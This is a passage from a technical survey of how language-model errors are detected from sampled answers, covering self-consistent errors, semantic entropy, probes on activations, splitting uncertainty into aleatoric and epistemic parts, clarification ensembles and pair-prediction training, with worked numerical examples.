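If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, that answer's vote share is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, just as for a fact the model knows well. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers per question at T = 0.5 and counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the wrong greedy answer. They called all other errors inconsistent, a category that roughly matches confabulations.

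The study counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up more of the errors in larger models, so resampling can detect a smaller share of those models' errors.

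The number of errors counted as self-consistent depends on the temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer 80% of the time at T = 1 and the right one 20% of the time. The chance of 15 wrong answers in a row is about 4% at T = 1 but 40% at T = 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would therefore have varied at T = 1.

Such errors also occur in newer models. Pawar and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.4, found that when a model got a question wrong, all its samples often fell into one cluster. This happened on 39% of the wrongly answered questions in AmbigQA and on 99% of those in a set of financial summaries full of similar names and figures. The 99% figure may be inflated, because the program clustered answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, which can be very similar for two summaries that differ in one figure.

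### Where these errors come from

Training with log loss makes a model match its training text, so the model also learns the misconceptions in that text. If 97% of the training passages that name Australia's capital gave it as Sydney, the model should give that wrong answer about 97% of the time. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later supervised training as possible causes of errors that repeat across samples, but they tested neither.

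Reasoning can also make a model repeat its mistakes. Majority voting works best when different mistakes lead to different answers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The rate rose for both models on all five sets of problems tested.

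Reasoning also made errors rarer, as the share of problems on which most samples were wrong fell from 37% to 14% on average. But the remaining errors were more likely to recur. The study suggests that the reasoning commits the model to an answer before the model writes it down, though it didn't identify the faulty steps. In the smaller model, after controlling for five other signals, a high probability for the answer tokens was associated with a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on.

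On multiple-choice questions, samples can agree because of the order of the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content across orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. If fifty samples all choose C, their agreement may partly reflect a bias toward the third position.

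### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Some prompts lead a model away from an answer that it gives reliably elsewhere. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a semantic illusion if the model gets the original question wrong but an equivalent rewording right. (It uses "confabulation" for an error that survives every rewording, which is almost the opposite of the meaning here.)

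Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted errors by whether the model knew the answer and whether it was certain. They first gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, each preceded by three worked examples. For each question, they took one greedy answer and five samples at T = 0.5. A model counted as knowing the answer if all six were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. They set aside the remaining questions, which made up fewer than 6% of the total.

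They then put different text in front of the questions each model knew and checked its greedy answer. Some prefixes asked for accuracy, some imitated a persona, and others were ordinary requests for help with a tricky question. One told a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a test. The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, question set and type of prefix. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, so the prefix may not explain every change.

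To check that the models had the knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes while processing text) towards the average pattern for right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports sorting the errors this way, although most errors of both kinds remained.

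They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, and by semantic entropy across ten samples at T = 1. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the three models and their post-trained versions, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers to known questions counted as certain. The models got at most 14% of the known questions wrong, so confident errors would affect at most about 6% of those questions.

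If right and wrong answers overlap in certainty, some errors will count as confident wherever the threshold is set. The existence of confident errors is therefore less informative than their tendency to recur on the same questions under different prefixes. For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by the first token's probability, the confident errors under two prefixes overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random groups of errors of the same size.

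Simhi and colleagues also repeated the semantic entropy test on Mistral models at T = 0.5, and even more errors counted as certain than at T = 1. They present this as evidence that confident errors aren't limited to one temperature. One would also expect the increase because lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found similar shares of confident errors, from 10% to 40%. It also compared Mistral with its post-trained version. About a fifth of the original model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the post-trained model's errors had one of at least 0.9. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters was as certain of its errors as one with 9 billion, or slightly more certain.

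Rewording the question could expose many of these errors, since by definition the model gives the right answer under another prompt. It wouldn't expose a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

### Whether a higher temperature would expose them

A higher temperature does not necessarily reveal any errors that a lower one hides. Suppose a model, when asked for the capital of Australia, strongly favors Sydney and assigns these invented logits to the next token.

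| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 12 | 99.0% | 73.1% | 28.0% | 5.1% |
| Melbourne | 6 | 0.25% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Perth | 5 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Canberra | 4 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 irrelevant tokens | 0 each | 0.6% | 24.5% | 69.3% | 93.4% |

Raising the temperature makes samples agree on Sydney less often, but nearly all of the probability that Sydney loses goes to irrelevant tokens. Canberra's probability never exceeds about 0.5%, and Melbourne and Perth are more likely than Canberra at every temperature. At T = 2, about seven samples in ten would be irrelevant, and the chance of seeing Canberra at least once in ten samples would be 5%.

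The loss of agreement between samples isn't evidence of an error either. If the model had the facts right, with a logit of 12 for Canberra and 4 for Sydney, its samples would scatter in exactly the same way, so the shape of the distribution doesn't show which of the two models is wrong.

A higher temperature can make errors easier to detect if the model is slightly less confident when it is wrong. Suppose it gives its right answers 99.9% probability and its wrong ones 99%, with a single alternative in each case. At T = 1, ten samples all agree 99% of the time when the model is right and 90% when it is wrong. At T = 2, the figures are 73% and 38%, so disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones better. But anyone who can see the token probabilities could find the same difference from one answer.

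Evidence from real models also suggests that moderate increases in temperature expose few of these errors. Pawar and colleagues found that most HotpotQA questions still had a single cluster at T = 1.2. Simhi and colleagues repeated their sorting of known and unknown questions with different prompts, answer lengths, numbers of samples and temperatures up to 1.5. On average, two versions agreed on 92% to 94% of the questions, which suggests that higher temperatures rarely produced a right answer where the model had given none. Orly and colleagues did find questions on which a little randomness turned a wrong greedy answer into a right one, but the right answer to those questions was presumably already almost as likely as the wrong one.

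### Token probabilities and raw logits

Token probabilities can still differ between questions when every sample has the same meaning. Pawar and colleagues looked at questions whose samples all fell into one cluster of meaning. On six of seven question sets, the median token uncertainty was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the set, had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer.

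*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw logits instead. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so for two tokens, logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities (88% and 12%) as logits of 2 and 0. The paper argues that the discarded level reflects how well training covered similar inputs, citing earlier work in which networks produced higher logits for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones.

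Their method samples several answers and clusters them by meaning, as for semantic entropy. When all n answers fall into one cluster, the uncertainty is

U = −(1/n) sum_s (1/N_s) sum_i z(s_i)

where N_s is the number of tokens in answer s and z(s_i) is the logit of its i-th token. Low logits therefore mean high uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA and CSQA, a set of questions in Chinese.

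| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, one cluster only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

When all sampled answers to a question fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is zero. Its AUROC on such questions is therefore 0.5, and any informative score would beat it. Semantic Energy does better than chance on them, but not by enough to rely on when nearly half of the answers are wrong, as Ma and colleagues report for some datasets. They used semantic entropy as their baseline, so their results don't show whether raw logits work better than ordinary token probabilities. Tan and colleagues tested other models and found that the average token log-probability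 had AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors.

The theory behind the method is also uncertain. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly determine the overall logit level that the method relies on. This level also can't be recovered from interfaces that report only log-probabilities, so the method needs a model whose logits the user can read.

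### Classifiers trained on internal activations

Tan and colleagues tested whether probes trained on internal activations could detect self-consistent errors. For each model, they made two test sets, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table shows averages calculated from their published AUROCs for four models and two question sets.

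| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy collapses almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors whose samples all had the same meaning. The probe results are more informative. The activations contain some evidence of error even when every sample gives the same wrong answer, but less than when the wrong answers vary. A probe trained on one subject also loses some accuracy on another.

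Simhi and colleagues used probes to decide when a model should refuse to answer. Methods based on sampling or entropy stopped many errors overall, but far fewer of the confident errors on questions whose answers the model knew. An ordinary probe did almost as well on these as on other errors. When they raised the share of confident errors in the probe's training examples to 65%, the probe beat existing methods by 1% to 5%. They describe confident errors as an open problem.

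### Comparison with a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from the first model's probe. The second model has to process the answer only once, without generating text.

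A larger second model helped most. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen2.5-7B's probe. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the smaller model's probe zero weight. These large models may help mostly because they know more. But adding a probe on a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also raised the combined score to 0.845, although that probe alone scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-7B's. The two probes must therefore have detected partly different errors.

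Other studies found more overlap between models' errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of them wrong, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those (71%). The expected rate, given how often each model chose each wrong option, was 38%. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be due to chance.

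These figures are compatible with the 9.6% because they count only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right. A question with four options also has only three wrong answers, whereas an open question has many. But the overlap may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, as were models from the same developer or with the same architecture. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got 6 of the 46 science questions wrong. All four chose the same option on at least one of these, though the answer key may be wrong for a few of the questions.

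## Questions with several right answers

When a question has several right answers, a model's samples can differ without any gap in its knowledge. In the earlier example of medication for type 2 diabetes, from Tomov and colleagues, a model that names metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors equally often, all of them correct, has a semantic entropy of 1.10 nats. If a model is asked which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack and guesses evenly among insulin, cortisol and dopamine, it has the same semantic entropy, although only insulin is right.

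### Dividing uncertainty into two parts

To tell such cases apart, Tomov and colleagues compare the model's distribution over meanings, p, with a true distribution, q, which gives every right answer its share and every wrong answer nothing. They divide the total uncertainty as follows:

−sum_y q(y) ln p(y) = −sum_y q(y) ln q(y) + sum_y q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

The left side is the cross-entropy, the model's average surprisal on answers drawn from the true distribution. On the right, the entropy of the true distribution is the aleatoric part, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's is the epistemic part. The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions match exactly.

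One of their questions asks for one component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs. They put the true shares at 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. The table compares a model that matches these shares with an invented one that answers "heat" 80% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 10% of the time.

| In nats | Matching model | Model that favours heat |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's answers | 1.09 | 0.64 |
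| Aleatoric part | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.48 |
| Total | 1.09 | 1.57 |

Judged by semantic entropy, the matching model looks more uncertain, although its epistemic part is zero.

### Why entropy works with one right answer

If only one answer is right, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is −ln p(y), where y is that answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two bounds that connect the epistemic part to the entropy of p.

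High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a spread-out distribution can't give much probability to any one answer, including the right one. If there are K possible answers and the entropy is at least δ, the most probability that any answer can have is the α that solves

−α ln α − (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(K − 1)) = δ

and the epistemic part is at least −ln α. With three possible answers and an entropy of 0.95 nats, α is 0.6, so the epistemic part is at least 0.51 nats.

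Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. If the entropy is at most δ, and δ is below ln 2, the top answer has at least some probability γ. The epistemic part is then at most −ln γ if the top answer is right and at least −ln(1 − γ) if it is wrong. Confident errors are so costly that a model with a low average loss L can't make many of them:

Pr(epistemic part ≤ −ln γ, given entropy ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L/(−ln(1 − γ) × Pr(entropy ≤ δ))

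Suppose a model's average loss is 0.3 nats and its entropy is at most 0.325 nats on 80% of questions, so γ is 0.9. Each confident error adds at least 2.30 nats of loss, so the top answer must be right on at least 84% of the low-entropy questions. The model could still repeat the same error in every sample on up to 16% of them. If the entropy were this low on only 10% of questions, the lower bound on accuracy would be negative and therefore uninformative.

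### Why it can't work in general

When several answers may be right, no formula that uses only the model's distribution can measure epistemic uncertainty, defined here as the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. For any model distribution p over K answers, the true distribution might be p itself, in which case the divergence is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under p. That probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least ln K. Semantic entropy, vote share and any other score computed from p have the same value in both cases.

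For the model that names three diabetes drugs equally often, the epistemic part is zero if all three are equally right and 1.10 nats if only one is right. Taking more samples would improve the estimate of p but would not show which case applies.

This proof concerns what is possible when nothing is known about the truth, so it doesn't show how badly entropy performs on typical questions. Tomov and colleagues also point out that ambiguity would do no harm if its extent were known. If two answers are known to be equally right, a model that splits its probability evenly between them has no epistemic uncertainty, while one that puts 90% on one of them has 0.51 nats. Low entropy would then be a bad sign, but a user who doesn't know how many answers are right can't tell whether it is good or bad.

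### A test with answer frequencies

To measure the problem, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They started from AmbigQA and from MAQA, a set of questions with several right answers, and rephrased each to ask for exactly one answer. For every right answer, they searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the answer and a keyword from the question. A language model then checked whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, this left 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. The finished sets have 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

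They sampled 30 answers per question from the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B to estimate each model's distribution. The table shows how often a score ranked two questions correctly by epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. Each cell gives the lowest and highest result among the six models.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
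| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random. That is fair for MAQA, but on AmbigQA semantic entropy does somewhat better than chance. They attribute this to the many AmbigQA questions for which nearly all the passages support one answer. On the most ambiguous questions, several scores ranked epistemic uncertainty worse than chance.

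Larger models made the contrast sharper. The table shows results for semantic entropy with four base models from the Gemma 3 family.

| Model size | TriviaQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 |

A small model often knows none of the right answers and guesses, so its entropy is high when its epistemic uncertainty is high. A large model knows more of them, and its answers may vary because several are right. If this trend continues, semantic entropy on ambiguous questions will be least useful for the most capable models.

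After post-training, entropy fell to zero on most questions, including those with several right answers. The post-trained models nearly always repeated one answer, and their distributions were further from the reference than the base models' distributions.

### Objections to frequency as truth

A model that always answers "oxygen" when asked for one component of the fire triangle is always right. But the study assigns a probability of 1% to any right answer that never appears in the samples, so this model has an epistemic part of about 2.2 nats, compared with 3.5 nats for a model that always gives the wrong answer "nitrogen". The measure therefore treats repeating one right answer as a serious lack of knowledge. That makes sense if the user wants to know how common each answer is, but not if the user asked for only one component. A model that repeats one right answer also has a semantic entropy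 of zero, so part of semantic entropy's poor result follows from its definition, not from a failure to detect false answers.

How often Wikipedia mentions a drug is also a doubtful guide to how often it is the right one to take. Tomov and colleagues repeated the counts with two other large text collections and got similar distributions. With all three, the result for semantic entropy with Gemma 3 12B on MAQA stayed between 0.53 and 0.55. The counts are evidently stable, but this doesn't establish that a well-informed model should match them, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. The scores fell further when they allowed for chance variation in the counts, but this is weak support for their conclusion, because making the reference less precise would lower almost any score.

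The estimate of the model's own distribution has a flaw too. As written, the formula adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster, so a common answer counts both for appearing often and for its high probability. With many samples, a 70/30 split between two fixed strings would become 84/16, the same change as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5. This would exaggerate the distance from a true distribution spread over several answers, though it isn't clear how much it affects the ranking of questions.

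Sampling temperature also changes the measured epistemic part. The study used each model's default settings. If answers are one token long, raising T from 1 to 2 for the model that favours "heat" would lower that answer's share from 80% to 59% and the epistemic part from 0.48 to 0.12 nats. The change would not affect the model's weights or whatever knowledge they hold.

A test that counts wrong answers avoids most of these objections. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gave full credit to an answer that matched any of the listed right answers. On questions with little ambiguity, errors were rare at low semantic entropy and common at high. On very ambiguous questions, the error rate was similar at low and high entropy. One example, from AmbigQA, is a question about what it is called when you mix up the letters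 of a word. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are both acceptable, so a model that alternates between them looks uncertain without making an error.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from the study that introduced MAQA, which found that entropy and agreement between answers still worked reasonably well on questions with several answers. But the models in that study had to list all the right answers at once, which is a different task from giving one.

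Even standard tests contain some ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues had a language model label the questions in TriviaQA, and it marked about 16% as underspecified. Tomov and colleagues treat TriviaQA as having one right answer per question, but in their example from it, the only answer listed for where in England Judi Dench was born is "Yorkshire", although "York" would also be right.

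### Semantic entropy as aleatoric uncertainty

Some researchers classify semantic entropy the other way round. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, divide the uncertainty of a single model into

total = H(p) + average of KL(p, p′)

Here H(p) is the model's own semantic entropy, which they call aleatoric. The average, which they call epistemic, is over the distributions p′ of other plausible models, weighted by how plausible each model is. Their method estimates only the semantic entropy.

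This split and the one by Tomov and colleagues can classify the same ignorance differently. Suppose a model has never seen someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, for an entropy of 5.90 nats. If every other plausible model also spreads its probability evenly, the models don't disagree, and Aichberger and colleagues would classify all the uncertainty as aleatoric. Tomov and colleagues would classify all of it as epistemic, because the person has only one birthday.

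The next table lists four cases where a model splits its probability evenly between two answers. In the rows where other models disagree, half of them give 90% to one answer and half give 90% to the other.

| Right answers | Other plausible models | Semantic entropy | Distance from truth | Distance from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, equally | Also split evenly | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, equally | Disagree | 0.69 | 0 | 0.51 |
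| Only one | Also split evenly | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Only one | Disagree | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy is the same in all four rows. A user would want to know the distance from the truth, but computing it requires the right answers. Distance from other models can be computed without them, but it is misleading in the two middle rows.

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, make the same distinction. Their example is a request to name a way to measure the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. A knowledgeable model might give two real methods, mentioning exploding stars in one sample and the delayed light of distant quasars in another. A model without the knowledge might invent a method based on "intergalactic neutrino winds" and then a different one. Park and Cho call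 the first kind of variation aleatoric and the second epistemic. But semantic entropy rises in both cases, because it depends only on how the answers divide into meanings.

Both papers also propose ways to find different meanings with fewer samples. Aichberger and colleagues look for the words that matter most to an answer's meaning, replace them with likely alternatives and let the model continue. Park and Cho lower the score of any next token that would make the new answer resemble an earlier one:

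ln q′(token) = ln p(token) − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

The number λ sets how strongly the program avoids repetition. These samples are more varied than the model's ordinary output, so to keep the added variety from inflating the entropy, the program weights each sample by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the altered procedure. The methods estimate the spread of meanings more efficiently, but they can't show whether the spread comes from ignorance.

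*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) helps explain the disagreement over labels by pointing out that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty moves with the information and the models under consideration. A question about "this country" has a single answer for a program that knows where the user is, but not for one that sees only the text. The label "aleatoric" therefore depends partly on what one assumes the system could find out.

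### Clarifying the question

Some questions have several answers only because they leave something out. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the example "Who is the president of this country?" Their program asks a language model for possible clarifications, such as "This country refers to the US", adds each one to the question and samples answers to every version. It then divides the entropy of the pooled answers:

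H(Y) = I(Y; C) + average of H(Y | C)

Y is the answer and C is the clarification. Hou and colleagues use the mutual information I(Y; C), which measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The remaining term is the average entropy of the answer once the question is clear.

Suppose a question has two equally likely clarifications, and the model's answers split evenly between two names, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the model always gives one name under the first clarification and the other under the second, all of that entropy is aleatoric, meaning it comes from the question's ambiguity. If it gives each name half the time under both, the mutual information between clarification and answer is zero and all of the entropy remains after clarification, which suggests that the model doesn't know the answer.

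Hou and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5's uncertainty could distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. They used 200 AmbigQA questions and sampled ten answers to each version of a question at T = 0.5. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.717 with clarifications written by GPT-4, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. With the dataset's own clarifications it reached 0.898, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right ones.

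The improvement looks smaller on newer models. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, repeated the procedure with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B, and got AUROCs from 0.640 to 0.720 on AmbigQA. They argue that using answers makes the estimate of ambiguity depend partly on the model's ignorance. A model that knows too little may make the same guess under every clarification, which hides a real ambiguity, or it may answer two equivalent clarifications differently, which suggests an ambiguity that isn't there.

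To check this, Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered. On AmbigQA, smaller models detected ambiguity less well than larger ones, by up to 4.2 AUROC points out of 100, although the questions were equally ambiguous. On a set of database queries the results were less consistent, and the smaller Claude model did better with one method. They also found correlations of up to about 0.5 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. These correlations are weaker evidence of contamination, because ambiguous questions may also tend to be hard.

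Their alternative groups the clarifications by meaning, without using answers, and computes the entropy of the groups, optionally weighting each by a language model's estimate of its plausibility. Over three sets of questions, the weighted version had an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the better of two methods that use answers, and it needed far less text. Neither average is high enough to identify ambiguous questions reliably. The two approaches can also disagree for good reason, because an ambiguity in the question doesn't always affect the answer. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether one measures to the highest occupied floor or to the tip.

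Clarification doesn't help when a question is clear but has several right answers. No rewording of "What is one component of the fire triangle?" would make heat the only correct answer unless it named heat. Hou and colleagues assume that unclear wording is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, so their method would count the variation between heat, fuel and oxygen as epistemic. Nahum and colleagues exclude such questions from their scope. The diabetes question falls in between because a doctor could narrow the choice by asking about the patient's kidneys and other medicines but might still have more than one good option.

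Ambiguity can also be used to adjust an error detector. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, then combined them according to an estimate of how ambiguous the question was. This improved error prediction for all six uncertainty scores they tested. Estimating the ambiguity was harder. With Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy alone separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, while a classifier trained on internal activations reached 0.73. For medical questions, *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) notes that methods of this kind must work within the response times users accept, and that generating many clarifications or consulting several models takes time.

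### Feeding answers back

Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that doesn't require the question to be unclear. The program asks the question, puts the model's answer into the prompt as a possible answer, and asks again. The idea is that a model that knows the right answers shouldn't be swayed by a suggestion, while a model that is guessing will tend to adopt it. The score is the mutual information between successive answers c_1 and c_2:

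I = sum p(c_1, c_2) ln(p(c_1, c_2)/(p(c_1) p(c_2)))

Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If its second response is independent of its first, the mutual information I is zero. If it repeats its first response 80% of the time, I is 0.19 nats, and if it always repeats it, I is 0.69 nats. Semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in all three cases, so the method uses information that ordinary samples lack.

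Park and Cho state that the method assumes successive answers are independent under the true distribution, so any dependence comes from missing knowledge. But a language model may repeat a suggestion because its training text often repeats itself, even if it knows other right answers. It may also stick to a learned misconception whatever the prompt suggests, which gives a score of zero even though the answer is false. Tomov and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic, citing research on how models behave when a prompt contradicts what they learned. In their tests, the method did about as well as semantic entropy on TriviaQA and was close to chance on MAQA.

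### Ensembles

The traditional way to isolate epistemic uncertainty is to compare several models. If p̄ is their average distribution, then

H(p̄) = disagreement among the models + average entropy of each model

Clarification uses the same formula but counts disagreement as aleatoric instead of epistemic. Disagreement among models cannot exceed H(p̄), so when a question has one right answer, strong disagreement implies high entropy and therefore a high epistemic part. This explains the three-model ensemble's good results on TriviaQA.

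Disagreement between models stops tracking epistemic uncertainty when several answers are right. Suppose three models are each certain of a different component of the fire triangle. Their disagreement is at its maximum, ln 3, yet their average distribution is almost exactly the true one. On MAQA, the ensemble's disagreement ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty no better than chance. Using three models from different developers only roughly approximates sampling from all the models that one set of training data would allow, but the fire triangle counterexample would apply to a perfect ensemble too.

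Hou and colleagues tried a substitute that takes less compute, giving one model five different sets of worked examples. The average estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was 0.13 nats for both ambiguous and clear questions, and the estimates distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.536, where 0.5 is chance. Changing the examples doesn't produce the range of models that the formula requires.

### Predicting pairs of answers

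Training a model on pairs of answers can get around the impossibility proof, because the pairs contain information that a single distribution lacks. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict the first from the question alone and the second after seeing the first. They compare seeing the first answer to peeking at a classmate's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

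Their example is a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads. It may know that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to distinguish coins with opposite biases. Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Seeing one head makes it likely that the coin favours heads, which raises the chance of a second head to 82%. For a fair coin, it would stay at 50%. Johnson and colleagues turn the change into two measures:

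V(y) = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

C(y) = p(y)/p(y | y)

Here p(y | y) is the probability the model gives answer y after seeing y as the other answer. For the biased coins, V is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, which is the square of 0.4, the distance between the predicted 50% and the true 90% or 10%. For a fair coin, V is 0 and C is 1.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, V equals the average squared error of its probabilities. They also prove that the share of its answers that the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average of C. If half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, a coin that lands heads once will always land heads, so C is 0.5. A model that guesses between heads and tails gives an impossible answer half the time, which is the most the bound allows.

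Tests on images that people label differently show the advantage over ensembles. More than 50 people had labelled each image, so the researchers could compare the model's probabilities with how often people chose each label. The table gives the average squared error, summed over the possible labels, and each method's own estimate of that error.

| Method | Estimated error, standard task | Actual error | Estimated error, harder task | Actual error |
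|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-network ensemble | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Best pair-prediction model | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

On the harder task, which had extra labels and partly scrambled images, the ensemble's error nearly tripled but its estimate stayed the same. The networks agreed with one another while missing the same patterns. The pair-prediction model also missed them, but its estimate rose with its error.

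Johnson and colleagues also trained a small language model to make statements about the digits of π. The answer to a question about digit 24 could be "Sure, that is the number 6" or "That's an even number", so correct answers varied in both wording and meaning. The share of false statements was generally slightly below the theoretical limit. When the researchers used C to discard the least reliable statements, no more false ones remained than when they used the model's probabilities or the size of its meaning clusters. C should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, usually because the first answer was malformed and unlike anything in training.

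The language model had only 19 million parameters, and the researchers could generate as many pairs of answers as they liked, but most questions in ordinary training text don't come with two independent answers. Copies of one web page wouldn't be independent, and a model trained on them would learn to repeat the first answer regardless of what it knew. The guarantee also covers only answers that the source would never give. If people who answer a question often repeat a misconception, a model that learns their answers perfectly will give that misconception a C of 1.

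## Creative variety and factual unreliability

People often want a model's output to vary for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Someone who asks for ten opening lines of a poem wants them to differ, but repeated requests for a date of birth should return the same date. Temperature affects both kinds of request in the same way because the softmax formula contains only the logits and T.

### A line of verse and a year of birth

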